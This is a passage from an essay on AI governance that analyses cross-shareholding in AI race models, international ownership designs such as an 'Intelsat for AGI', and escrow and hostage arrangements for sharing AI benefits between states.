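Wide ownership might also make the race to AGI less dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that Bova applied to the windfall clause. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers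 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in one case in n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, each team chooses full safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

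Shares fit easily into the model by Armstrong and colleagues, who don't discuss them. If two teams that care only about profit each own 20% of the other, the winner keeps 80 of every 100 units and the loser receives 20, a quarter as much, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.75. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams with μ = 1, calculated using the paper's formulas.

| What each team owns | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
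|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of its rival | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 20% of its rival | 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| A third of its rival | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 20% of its rival, with security worth nine times as much as profit | 0.98 | 49% | 66% | 66% |

Shares help in every column, but they help much less when teams know their own capability. A stock market listing may therefore have mixed effects, since listed companies must disclose information about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But with 20% cross-holdings, it is slightly safer for both teams to know each other's capability as well as their own than for each to know only its own.

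In the last row, states care about more than money. Of every 100 units at stake, 90 are security, which goes entirely to the winner, and only 10 are profit. The winner gets 98 and the loser 2, so the shares barely change anything.

Bostrom accepts most of this. He expects the United States might refuse to sell its best AI systems abroad, since they could help with military planning, drones and cyberattacks, and very fast growth would itself produce military power. China could then own 20% of AGI Corp and receive a fifth of its profits while only Americans used its best products. He thinks a rival might build its own AGI even if it held many shares and trusted the United States to honour them. For now, he writes, the profits and votes the model would offer rivals are "certainly not enough" to make them abandon their own projects, though they might make those projects less urgent or smaller.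 A rival would have even more reason to race against a government project or a closely held company.

He also imagines that rivals might step back and rely on the shared project if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing could destroy everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. In its model, competitors can fear coming second so much that they race as if the danger didn't exist, however large the catastrophe. Shares might help more than warnings because they reduce the winner's advantage, though a dividend reduces only the financial part of it.

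The shares also have to matter to the people who decide how fast to develop AI. If private Chinese investors own the stake but party leaders set the pace, enmity may hardly change, which is partly why Bostrom wants political elites to invest personally. Ownership under his proposal could also be one-sided, with China investing in an American company but Americans owning nothing in China's, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a model of two competing states, enmity is only one of three influences. Shares don't change the other two, which are how much each side knows and how much performance it must give up for safety.

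### Buying a share is different from receiving one

An investor who buys a share at the market price pays roughly what it is worth. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of succeeding, and success would cost a small country $500 million by undercutting its exports. Ignoring interest and any premium for risk, $100 million is a fair price for the country to pay for shares that will be worth $400 million if AI succeeds and nothing if it doesn't.

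| What the country does | If AI succeeds | If AI fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds no shares | −$500 million | $0 | −$125 million |
| Buys shares at the market price | −$200 million | −$100 million | −$125 million |
| Receives the same shares as a gift | −$100 million | $0 | −$25 million |

Buying the shares is a hedge. It narrows the gap between the two outcomes from $500 million to $100 million but doesn't make the country any richer on average. The gift is a transfer that leaves the country $100 million better off whatever happens to the average investor. A leader that has promised poorer countries a portion of its future gains therefore has to give them shares or sell at a discount, because letting them buy at full price doesn't keep the promise. Selling $100 million of shares for $60 million, for example, is a gift of $40 million.

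Permission to buy shares is still valuable to people who would otherwise have no access, and buyers may make large gains if the market has underestimated AI. But buyers bear the risk themselves, and many people can't afford to buy. At the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic (2026) reported for a funding round in May, a 1% stake would have cost almost $10 billion and a 20% stake $193 billion.

Buying shares can also strengthen the leader. The developer can spend the money investors pay for new shares on getting further ahead. One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested that countries avoid this by buying only existing shares on efficient markets. A rival that buys a large stake also puts some of its savings where the host state can freeze them. That may make the rival more careful about starting a conflict, but it gives the leader more power over the rival.

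Bostrom considers whether anyone would need a large holding. If AI opened up the resources of space, one person with 1,000 galaxies could donate 0.1% of them and give everyone alive about ten solar systems. But this again relies on a promise, or only a hope, that the owner will be generous after winning. Bostrom acknowledges that people's behaviour may change after such a transformation, and that a visible shareholding would probably reassure rivals more.

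The difference between buying and receiving also matters for an objection from Wei Dai, who turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic to avoid adding to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or another permanent catastrophe). Dai thinks that founders and early investors have increased this risk, and that open investment would legitimise giving them enormous wealth or extra influence over the future. Bostrom replied that these people invested their time and money under the existing rules, so society should presume against confiscating their gains afterwards, and that praise and blame might be better tools. Governments could still tax them more, perhaps with an extra 10% on incomes or gains above $1 trillion, as long as rates didn't approach 100%.

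His reply is stronger for past decisions than for future ones. A government that announced a high tax now on gains from reckless development would change the incentives for people who haven't yet made their decisions, without punishing anyone retroactively. The tax also wouldn't remove the founders' votes. Selling shares to the world doesn't resolve Dai's objection either, because founders and early investors receive money for any shares they sell. If they gave some of their shares away, outsiders would gain a claim and the founders' reward would shrink. Such gifts would fit the model, since Bostrom hopes that charities with a duty to all humanity will own a significant part of the company, but the model doesn't require them.

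### Who can own frontier developers in late 2026

Bostrom wrote in June 2025 that anyone could buy shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, or in Meta, although a few people held controlling stakes in both. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. Large institutions from countries friendly to the United States could probably negotiate to buy shares in them, and other investors could buy shares in listed companies that had invested in these three, such as SoftBank.

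State-backed investors have already bought stakes in frontier AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024. The sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore joined Anthropic's in September 2025. Because they all paid for their stakes, these were investments by rich states rather than benefit sharing.

The public can now buy shares in more of these companies. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, went public in June 2026 with a share structure that gave Elon Musk extra votes. Anthropic's class A shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic reported selling 1.1 billion of them at $83 each. The sale raised $93.5 billion, almost $2 billion of which went to existing shareholders who were selling. In a separate private sale, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and three other technology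 companies bought $26 billion of class N shares.

These shares give investors around the world access to a frontier developer's profits, but very little control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class F share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to keep the company to its public mission. The trust would take over once enough founders had left. In *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report that the company has committed to $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases, which it has to pay before its shareholders receive anything. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware and has its main office in San Francisco, so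 the US government can easily exercise authority over it.

American law further limits what foreigners can buy. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign investments for threats to national security, and the president can block them. CFIUS examines attempts to gain control of a company and, under a 2018 law, can also examine smaller stakes in sensitive technology businesses if they come with a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to secret technical information. Bostrom notes that the government can allow an investment but cap the foreign holding or restrict the investor's votes and access to information. CFIUS generally does not review small purchases on a stock exchange that bring no influence.

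Screening therefore allows purchases of shares that provide income but blocks many purchases of shares that give investors power over the company. Bostrom's full model would need the United States to encourage strategic rivals to buy voting shares. He acknowledges that investors from hostile or sanctioned countries might need special waivers. China has the strongest reason to want a say in American AI, but it is among the investors that Washington is least likely to admit.

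CFIUS can also act after a purchase. The Chinese company Kunlun bought control of the dating app Grindr in 2016, and three years later it agreed to sell under pressure from the committee, which was worried about users' personal data. A forced sale of AI shares could look lawful and still defeat the purpose of buying them. Suppose a foreign fund bought shares for $100 million and had to sell them for $150 million, one year before they reached $10 billion. It would have made a 50% profit but missed almost all of the later gains.

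## A leading AI project owned by several countries

A foreigner who buys shares in an American developer has only the rights American law provides. If several governments jointly owned the leading AI project under a treaty, they could vote on what it built and who could use it. The best-known precedent is Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

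### How Intelsat shared a satellite network

The United States could have built the Intelsat network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the country led the world in communications satellites, although the Soviet Union had put the first satellite into orbit in 1957. But President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race and more influence in poorer countries. His government also expected that a system built by the telephone monopoly AT&T would serve only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations.

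In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. The main text, printed in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), made the members joint owners of the satellites in proportion to what each contributed. They expected the system to cost $200 million. Each member had as many votes as its percentage share, and the negotiators based the shares on estimates of international telephone traffic. The United States, the largest user, started with 60.1%. Its share would shrink as other countries joined, but the newcomers together could never hold more than 17%, which according to Forethought guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. (These figures don't quite fit together. Giving up 17% of 60.1% would leave 49.9%, so the starting share was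 probably closer to 61%.)

This majority didn't let the United States decide everything. On 14 kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and contracts, the members in favour needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. These decisions therefore needed the support of both the United States and other members. If the members were still deadlocked on certain questions after 60 days, 8.5 extra votes were enough. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5 between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but couldn't block them for ever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

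COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Members received a return on their investment and free access to the technical data. When bids were equally good, members also received contracts roughly in proportion to their shares. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

All sides expected the American lead to shrink, and the Europeans accepted the interim terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973. Published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), it tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared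 any excess equally. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. On a board of 20, the United States could use its 40% to block the first route, but 17 other governors could still overrule it. COMSAT stopped managing the system in 1979.

The Soviet Union set up a rival to Intelsat, Intersputnik, in 1971. Its *Establishment Agreement* called it an "open international organization", but it remained tiny. Other competitors did more harm. Countries launched their own satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. Intelsat had to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination forced it to make the same cuts in poor countries, where it could otherwise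 have charged far more. After the Cold War, the United States cared less about winning friends through Intelsat, and rich countries stopped supporting the arrangement. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

The United States gave up its majority peacefully, although roughly three years later than the interim agreement intended. This is encouraging for anyone who might hold a minority stake in an AI project, but the United States gave way while other countries were catching up. France and Germany launched their own satellite in 1974, and Europe had its own rocket by 1979. The United States also needed foreign governments for as long as the network operated, because it couldn't connect a call to another country without a ground station there.

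### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill adapts this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the semiconductor industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in chipmaking, to make it more likely that China will join later. Intelsat's history gives this reasoning some support, since Taiwan's government withdrew in 1976 and China joined the following year. Taiwan could still invest in the AGI project under the name Chinese Taipei.

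The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies could otherwise manage, and own the resulting models. Member countries would agree not to train very large models outside the project without its permission. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, though the project could change it.

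| Holder | Equity | How it gets the equity | Does it vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Reserved for them | Unclear |
| Later members, including companies and individuals | 23% | Buy it in stages | Countries only |

The 10% reserve is the part that comes closest to sharing the benefits of AI with the rest of the world. Half goes to countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. If 150 countries with a combined population of seven billion shared the reserve, and the project made a profit of $1 trillion, a country of ten million people would receive about $405 million, or $40 a person. A country of 1.4 billion would receive $10.3 billion, or a little over $7 a person.

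The reserve appears to be given away rather than sold at the market price, so the other owners would have to pay for it. If the project cost $1 trillion and the other owners all paid the same price per share, the United States would contribute about $578 billion and own 52%. The gift is small compared with the profits MacAskill has in mind, but it would make the project harder to justify to American taxpayers.

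A country would be in good standing if it hadn't trained models above the threshold without permission and hadn't attacked the members or committed other aggression against them. Besides its equity, it would get access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and commitments that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would lose all of this and be shut out of AI-related trade. The project's members would vote on who was in good standing, and the draft provides no outside court for appeals. The reserve is therefore a weak present claim, because the members who owe the money can decide that the recipient no longer qualifies.

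### Who could outvote whom

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and, according to MacAskill's main table, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which values to build into the AI, when to deploy it, when to release its weights and, in the draft treaty, whether to amend the treaty itself. The list doesn't include how much profit to pay out each year, so the United States could apparently choose to reinvest everything while the other owners waited for a payout.

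The two-thirds vote is a much weaker check than it looks, because the United States' share of the votes depends on which equity counts. Companies and individuals could buy part of the 23%, but their equity would carry no votes. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for member countries only, which suggests that the 10% reserve may not carry votes either. If only voting equity counts towards the total, the United States has the following share:

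| Equity owned by companies and individuals | US share if the reserve votes | US share if the reserve doesn't vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| 12% | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| 23% | 67.5% | 77.6% |

If companies and individuals buy the full 23%, the remaining equity is 77%, and the United States has 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. If the reserve doesn't vote, the United States reaches two-thirds once companies and individuals own 12%. It could also start with two-thirds of the votes, because the project would sell the 23% in stages and nobody can vote with unsold equity.

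Counting all the equity, including shares that can't vote, would cause the opposite problem. The United States would have 52% and need another 14.7%. If companies and individuals owned the full 23% and the reserve couldn't vote, the only other votes would be the eight other founders' 15%. Any of them with more than a third of a percentage point could block every major decision.

MacAskill doesn't say which count he means, and his footnotes don't settle it. His summary gives the United States "52% of votes", which fits a count of all the equity. But the draft treaty says only that votes are in proportion to equity and that companies get no votes, which fits the other count at least as well.

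If the United States can reach two-thirds of the votes alone, the founders' test is the only remaining check. It requires the support of six of the nine founders, so the United States would need five allies, and any four founders, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, could block it. But the draft treaty leaves this test out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States might then be able to change the AI's values, declare a country no longer in good standing, or rewrite the treaty without any allies. MacAskill warns that many of his details are probably wrong, and this omission looks more like an oversight than a plan, but it would be a serious flaw in a real treaty.

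Intelsat's rule was safer because it required 12.5 votes beyond those of the largest member, so that member could not decide alone, however large its share became. In the most lopsided case in the table, where the United States has 77.6% of the votes, it would still need more than half of its allies' votes. A cap on any one country's votes, like the 40% limit in Intelsat's later agreement, would also prevent one country from deciding alone.

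Countries that joined later would have little influence under any of these counts. If China bought the whole 23% and all the equity counted, the nine founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision over China's objections. One online critic of the proposal wrongly complained that the Five Eyes could do this by themselves. They share the 15% with four other countries and are one founder short of six. But the broader complaint is fair, since nine rich countries could make every important decision about a technology that affects everyone.

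MacAskill accepts that this is unjust to most of the world's people but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to put some limit on American power. A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), argues that if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the first project to build it might in effect become a world government. Replacing one ruler with democracies that represent a hundred million people would then matter far more than including all eight billion. This is a reasonable argument against dictatorship, but it gives people outside the coalition little assurance that they will be paid.

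### Why the United States might join, and why it might leave

According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the plan's central idea is to give other countries meaningful influence over only a few decisions. The United States would control the rest and have a near-monopoly on AGI. Its partners would share the cost, contribute researchers and help secure its chip supply.

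The allies could also put pressure on the United States by refusing to sell it the machines used to make advanced chips, offering them to China instead, or closing their markets to American AI. Or they could start their own joint project, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little. He thinks it would be giving up more if its leaders believed that AI was about to improve explosively, but that they probably won't believe this.

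Most of these reasons apply before AGI exists. As Forethought's Intelsat report points out, the United States might later make its own advanced chips or already have enough to develop AGI. It would then need its partners much less, just when their share of the profits became enormous. Under the plan, half of the project's computing capacity would be in other founding countries, and the founders would hold shutdown switches and separate pieces of the encrypted model weights to prevent the United States from taking over.

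Whether the United States gains by leaving the project depends heavily on what it would cost to replace the computing capacity abroad. Suppose the project makes 10,000 units of profit, output is proportional to computing capacity, and half the capacity is on US territory. The United States receives 5,200 if it stays and makes 5,000 if it leaves with only its half. But if it can replace the other half for 500, it makes 9,500 by leaving. Retaliation by the partners could reduce that amount, as could the switches if they work, but the equity itself would not.

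A treaty would make it more embarrassing for the United States to leave and might turn American officials and courts against leaving, but Congress could still override the treaty. The draft doesn't say what would happen to the models or the other members' investments if a country withdrew. Intelsat's interim agreement let a government leave on three months' notice once it had paid what it owed, but a departing government couldn't take a working global network with it.

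The timing of the renegotiation is another problem. MacAskill's treaty would be an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The companion note favours this because people would know more by then and could use advanced AI to help design better institutions. Waiting helped Intelsat's smaller members because the American lead was shrinking. If AI instead widens the American lead, the other members will negotiate the permanent terms when they are weakest. Forethought's report recognises that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its dominance is growing. The other members would be safer if their original rights stayed in force until they agreed to replace them, as those in Intelsat's interim agreement did.

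### A partnership in which allies have no votes

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western companies. It would pool money, chips, energy and researchers to train frontier models, and Taiwan would be a full partner. The main precedent is the programme to develop the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States led and several allies helped to fund. The allies belonged to tiers that reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received and how soon they got the aircraft.

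Belfield doubts that the United States would accept a system in which it could be outvoted or deadlocked. He expects it to inform and consult its allies and then decide for itself. The allies' influence would come from the terms they agreed before joining and from their ability to leave with their money and resources. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security services. That would reassure the United States about espionage, but it would leave the allies with less if the United States broke the agreement.

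Allies can credibly threaten to leave while the project needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. Belfield thinks they could use these resources, along with European energy and British and Canadian researchers, to build a competing project. He cites reports that the European Commission was considering proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. But he calls a competing project a distant second-best, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States to defend them against China. Once the original project had the chips it needed, an ally that left would mostly give up its own access.

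The allies would still gain something from being inside the project. Belfield argues that a government can't easily prepare a surprise attack with AI when its partners know when large training runs begin and how much computing power they use. Some of this information could also go to rivals to reassure them. He ranks an allied project above a purely private or national one for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last for feasibility. His plan may be closer to MacAskill's than it first appears. If the draft treaty lets the United States pass major decisions alone, MacAskill's founders would also depend on consultation, although they would have equity and half of the computing capacity.

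Neither plan offers much to China. Belfield considers a joint project with it neither feasible nor desirable, and MacAskill would let it buy a minority stake. By contrast, a draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would create an executive council that initially consists only of the United States and China. The council could act only if both agreed. It would enforce limits on AI development, so there would be no profits to divide. But China would have a veto because the agreement depends on its restraint, regardless of how much it had invested. A rival asked to give up its own AI programme is more likely to demand a veto like this than a 23% stake in an American-led project.

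MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that improvements in AI software will lead to only modest acceleration, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems safe. He doesn't plan to continue the work, but published it in case a crisis suddenly makes governments interested. American policy was moving in another direction in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter reported, under the headline "Trump tells allies AI power comes first", that President Trump was redefining what it means to be an American ally.

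## Compute and money held in escrow or on foreign soil

Votes in a joint AI project are of little use once its strongest member has left. A deposit can still penalize that member, because the member hands over an asset before winning and forfeits it by breaking the deal.

Suppose the United States promises a group of countries a share of its AI profits and places $200 billion in gold with a Swiss bank as security. The parties have to agree in advance on what releases the gold (a missed payment, for example), who judges whether that has happened (perhaps a panel of arbitrators) and who then receives it. The bank returns the gold if the United States pays until the agreement ends, but if the United States stops paying, it loses the gold and whatever the countries were giving it in return. Two rival powers could also each make a deposit, and the one that broke the agreement would lose its deposit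 to the other.

### Why a hostage should be worth more to its giver

Economists call a deposit of this kind a hostage. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes a buyer who orders rice for delivery next month. The seller worries that the buyer will back out, so he asks for cash in advance. But once he has the cash, he may be tempted to keep it and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer leaves his eldest son with the seller instead, the buyer has a strong reason to complete the deal, and the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy.

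Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business deals that require specialised investments, which are hard to reverse. His later book, *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), sets out a model. Suppose a supplier must spend $10 on equipment that is useful only for one buyer's order, and another $30 if it goes on to make the product. The product will be worth between $0 and $100 to the buyer, who learns the value only after the supplier has bought the equipment. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even, and the buyer cancels half the time. Now suppose the buyer posts a hostage worth $10 to each of them and loses it if he cancels. The price falls to $40, the buyer cancels only 30% of the time, and his average gain rises from $12.50 to $14.50. Giving a hostage can therefore benefit the giver, which is the main reason a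 leader might agree to give one.

In this example the hostage has to be worth as much to the supplier as to the buyer, because it compensates the supplier for the wasted equipment. Cash meets this requirement, but Williamson warns that a supplier who holds it may provoke a breach or claim one on a technicality. If the hostage only has to show that the giver is reliable, it's safer to choose something the holder doesn't want. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should offer the "ugly" one.

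Claim-holders in AI would want both deterrence and compensation. A deposit that is useless to them may make the leader hesitate, but it leaves them with nothing if the leader breaks the deal anyway. Escrow eases this conflict because the claim-holder can't simply keep the deposit, so it can be something both sides value. But both sides have to trust the custodian and the judge.

A hostage can also fail as a guarantee because the holder misjudges what it is worth to the giver. Friedman tells how King Stephen of England besieged Newbury Castle in the twelfth century. Its commander, John Marshal, promised to surrender if no army relieved him within three days, and handed over his son William as a guarantee. John used the truce to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen couldn't bring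 himself to kill William. An AI leader that can quickly build new data centres can similarly replace one it has placed abroad. If the host country relies on that data centre, it may be as unwilling as Stephen to carry out its threat and shut it down.

### The account that paid American claims against Iran

Hostile governments have successfully used escrow with each other. Iran and the United States set up a claims tribunal in 1981 to resolve the crisis that followed Iran's detention of 52 people at the American embassy in Tehran and the American freeze on Iranian assets (McAsey 2016, *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*). The tribunal, which sits in The Hague, decides claims arising from the break between the two countries.

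The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) describes how the deposit worked. When the two governments signed the agreement in January 1981, the United States moved about $8 billion of Iran's money into escrow accounts. It transferred another $2.04 billion in August, and $1 billion of that went into a "Security Account" at a Dutch bank, with Algeria's central bank as escrow agent. The account could be used only to secure and pay claims against Iran. Iran had to top it up promptly whenever the balance fell below $500 million, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award. Iran would then get back any remaining money.

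In a statement quoted by Daily Sabah (2016), the American secretary of state, John Kerry, said that the tribunal had resolved all of the roughly 4,700 private American claims in its first 20 years, leading to payments of more than $2.5 billion. That is over twice the account's opening balance, so the account needed top-ups to cover the awards. Under a 1990 settlement recorded by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, Iran paid $105 million from the account to end all the claims of less than $250,000, along with four other cases. According to the US Department of Justice's *Completed Programs*, only 1,066 of the 3,066 small claims succeeded, so many claimants received nothing. The successful claimants received everything they had originally lost but only about 35% of the interest.

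Iran replenished the account for years, partly with interest earned on the deposit. In November 1992 the balance fell to $253.6 million, and Iran stopped replenishing it. Iran later argued that the private claims still pending came to no more than $62 million before interest, so the account already held enough money. The tribunal replied that the agreement required Iran to keep $500 million in the account, whatever the remaining claims were worth. In 2000 it found that Iran had been breaking this rule for eight years, but it didn't order Iran to pay, because it expected Iran to comply.

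Iran still didn't pay. In its *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the tribunal formally requested that Iran replenish the account but acknowledged that it could not enforce its decisions. The United States had asked the tribunal to suspend Iran's own claims until Iran complied, but the tribunal held that it had no power to do that either. Iran maintained that it had paid every award and would add more money if an award required it.

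Money already in the Dutch bank therefore kept paying claims after Iran stopped honouring its promise to add more. A similar AI agreement would be safest if the leader deposited everything at the start. If the deposit had to grow with the leader's profits, the later instalments would again depend on the leader keeping its promise.

The account also secured the debts of the weaker side. The United States had already frozen Iran's money and lifted the freeze in exchange for an arrangement that included the account. Iran complained that the United States had made no matching deposit to cover awards against itself. In 2016, 35 years after the agreement, the United States settled a claim over money that Iran had paid for American weapons before its 1979 revolution. It returned $400 million and paid about $1.3 billion in interest. In an AI agreement, the stronger side, the leader, would make the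 deposit, probably without anyone having frozen its assets first.

### Cash, chips and computing time

Cash is the simplest deposit, but the amount would have to grow with what the leader owes. Suppose the rules require a deposit equal to one year's payment, and that payment grows from $10 billion to $1 trillion. The leader would have to add $990 billion just as it was becoming strong enough to refuse.

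American government bonds would be poor security for an American promise, because a government that broke the promise could also refuse to pay its bondholders. Shares in the leading developer would rise in value with its success, but they would depend on the law of its home state even if a Geneva bank held them. Gold or other governments' bonds, held outside the leading state's territory, would be harder for that state to cancel.

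Chips could let a claim-holder run AI systems itself, but they become outdated quickly. The table compares Nvidia's figures for the peak speed of three generations of its data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training AI.

| Chip and year of announcement | Trillion operations per second | Chips needed to match 100,000 A100s | Power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 100,000 | 40 megawatts |
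| H100 (2022) | 989 | 31,500 | 22 megawatts |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 13,900 | 14 megawatts |

If a country had put 100,000 A100s in escrow, 13,900 new chips could have done the same work four years later with about a third of the electricity. The market price of old chips may fall more slowly than this, especially during a shortage. But a claim-holder that wants to keep up with the leader cares about its share of the world's computing power, and that share shrinks as others build more. If the world total doubles every year, a deposit that starts at 20% of it falls to 10% after one year and 0.6% after five.

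The leader could promise to replace the chips with each new generation, but the claim-holder would depend on future deliveries. The claim-holder may do better to start using the chips immediately, since chips locked in a warehouse lose value while unused. This would be ordinary ownership rather than escrow, and if the agreement later collapsed, the claim-holder would keep the benefits it had already received.

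The country would also need a way to run the chips. A set of 100,000 B200s needs 100 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs about $70 million a year. Breakdowns are common in large clusters. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, mostly because of hardware problems. A country without spare parts and experienced engineers would struggle to keep such a cluster working. The country could run models that anyone can download, but the chips would not give it equal capabilities if the leader kept its best models to itself.

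A guaranteed allocation of computing time avoids most of these problems, because the developer supplies the chips, power, staff and models. Altman suggested on a podcast in 2024 that "universal basic compute" might replace universal basic income. Everyone would receive a slice of the computing power that runs a future model, such as GPT-7, and could use it, sell it or donate it to research.

Suppose a developer with five gigawatts of data centres gave a tenth of its capacity to the world's eight billion people. If each chip needed two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, they would share 250,000 chips, or one for every 32,000 people. Each person would get 2.7 seconds of one chip's time a day. Unlike a fixed deposit of chips, the allowance would grow with the developer's capacity, and people could pool their shares for larger projects.

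But the developer would keep operational control, so it could slow the service down, substitute an older model or cut off a whole country. People could sell their allowance only if the developer recognised the buyer, and the price would fall if users doubted that the service would continue. Universal basic compute may be a good way for a willing developer to share benefits, but it does little to restrain one that later decides not to share them.

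### Data centres in other countries

A leader could also place some of its working data centres abroad. Bostrom suggests that his proposed AGI company spread a significant portion of its data centres, and perhaps copies of its model weights, across several countries. The American government might be less likely to seize the company if it knew that important assets would remain out of its reach. If the American government broke its commitments anyway, other governments could seize the assets on their territory as a last resort.

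These data centres fit Williamson's description of a good hostage in one respect. If the foreign government seized one, the leader would lose a working part of its AI system, while the government might gain only buildings and machines it couldn't fully use, so it would have little reason to invent a breach. But being of limited use to the government also makes the data centre poor compensation if the leader does break the deal. Storing the weights there would make it more useful to the foreign government but also more tempting to seize.

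Stargate UAE, a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi, is a current example of an overseas site, though its purpose is commercial and diplomatic. Under the terms OpenAI announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build a one-gigawatt cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The UAE also agreed to fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

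Control of the chips is divided. The Emirati government controls the land and the police, and could cut off the electricity. The American companies run the machines and decide which models to put on them. The American government licenses exports of advanced chips, so it can block replacements. In November 2025 it allowed G42 to receive chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for its own use, subject to security and reporting requirements. At two kilowatts each, those chips would need about 70 megawatts, or 7% of the planned cluster's power.

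If the Emirates seized the cluster, OpenAI would lose a gigawatt of capacity, which would hurt, but it planned ten gigawatts in the United States through Stargate. The Emirates would lose American operators and future chips, and the United States could act against their investments in American data centres. They may therefore have more to lose from a break than the United States does, so the project offers little security for an American promise. A stronger hostage would be a site that the leader had paid for and couldn't easily replace, run by local staff who could keep it working without the leader's help. The leader might still be able to disable such a site remotely.

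Even a valuable site abroad protects other claim-holders only if its host is willing to act for them. Suppose the United States owes poorer countries $50 billion a year and stops paying. The Emirates could threaten to shut down the cluster they host, but if it earned them $5 billion a year, shutting it down would sacrifice that income for other countries' benefit. The United States could offer them another $1 billion a year to keep it running and still save $49 billion.

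## Shared keys and shutdown switches

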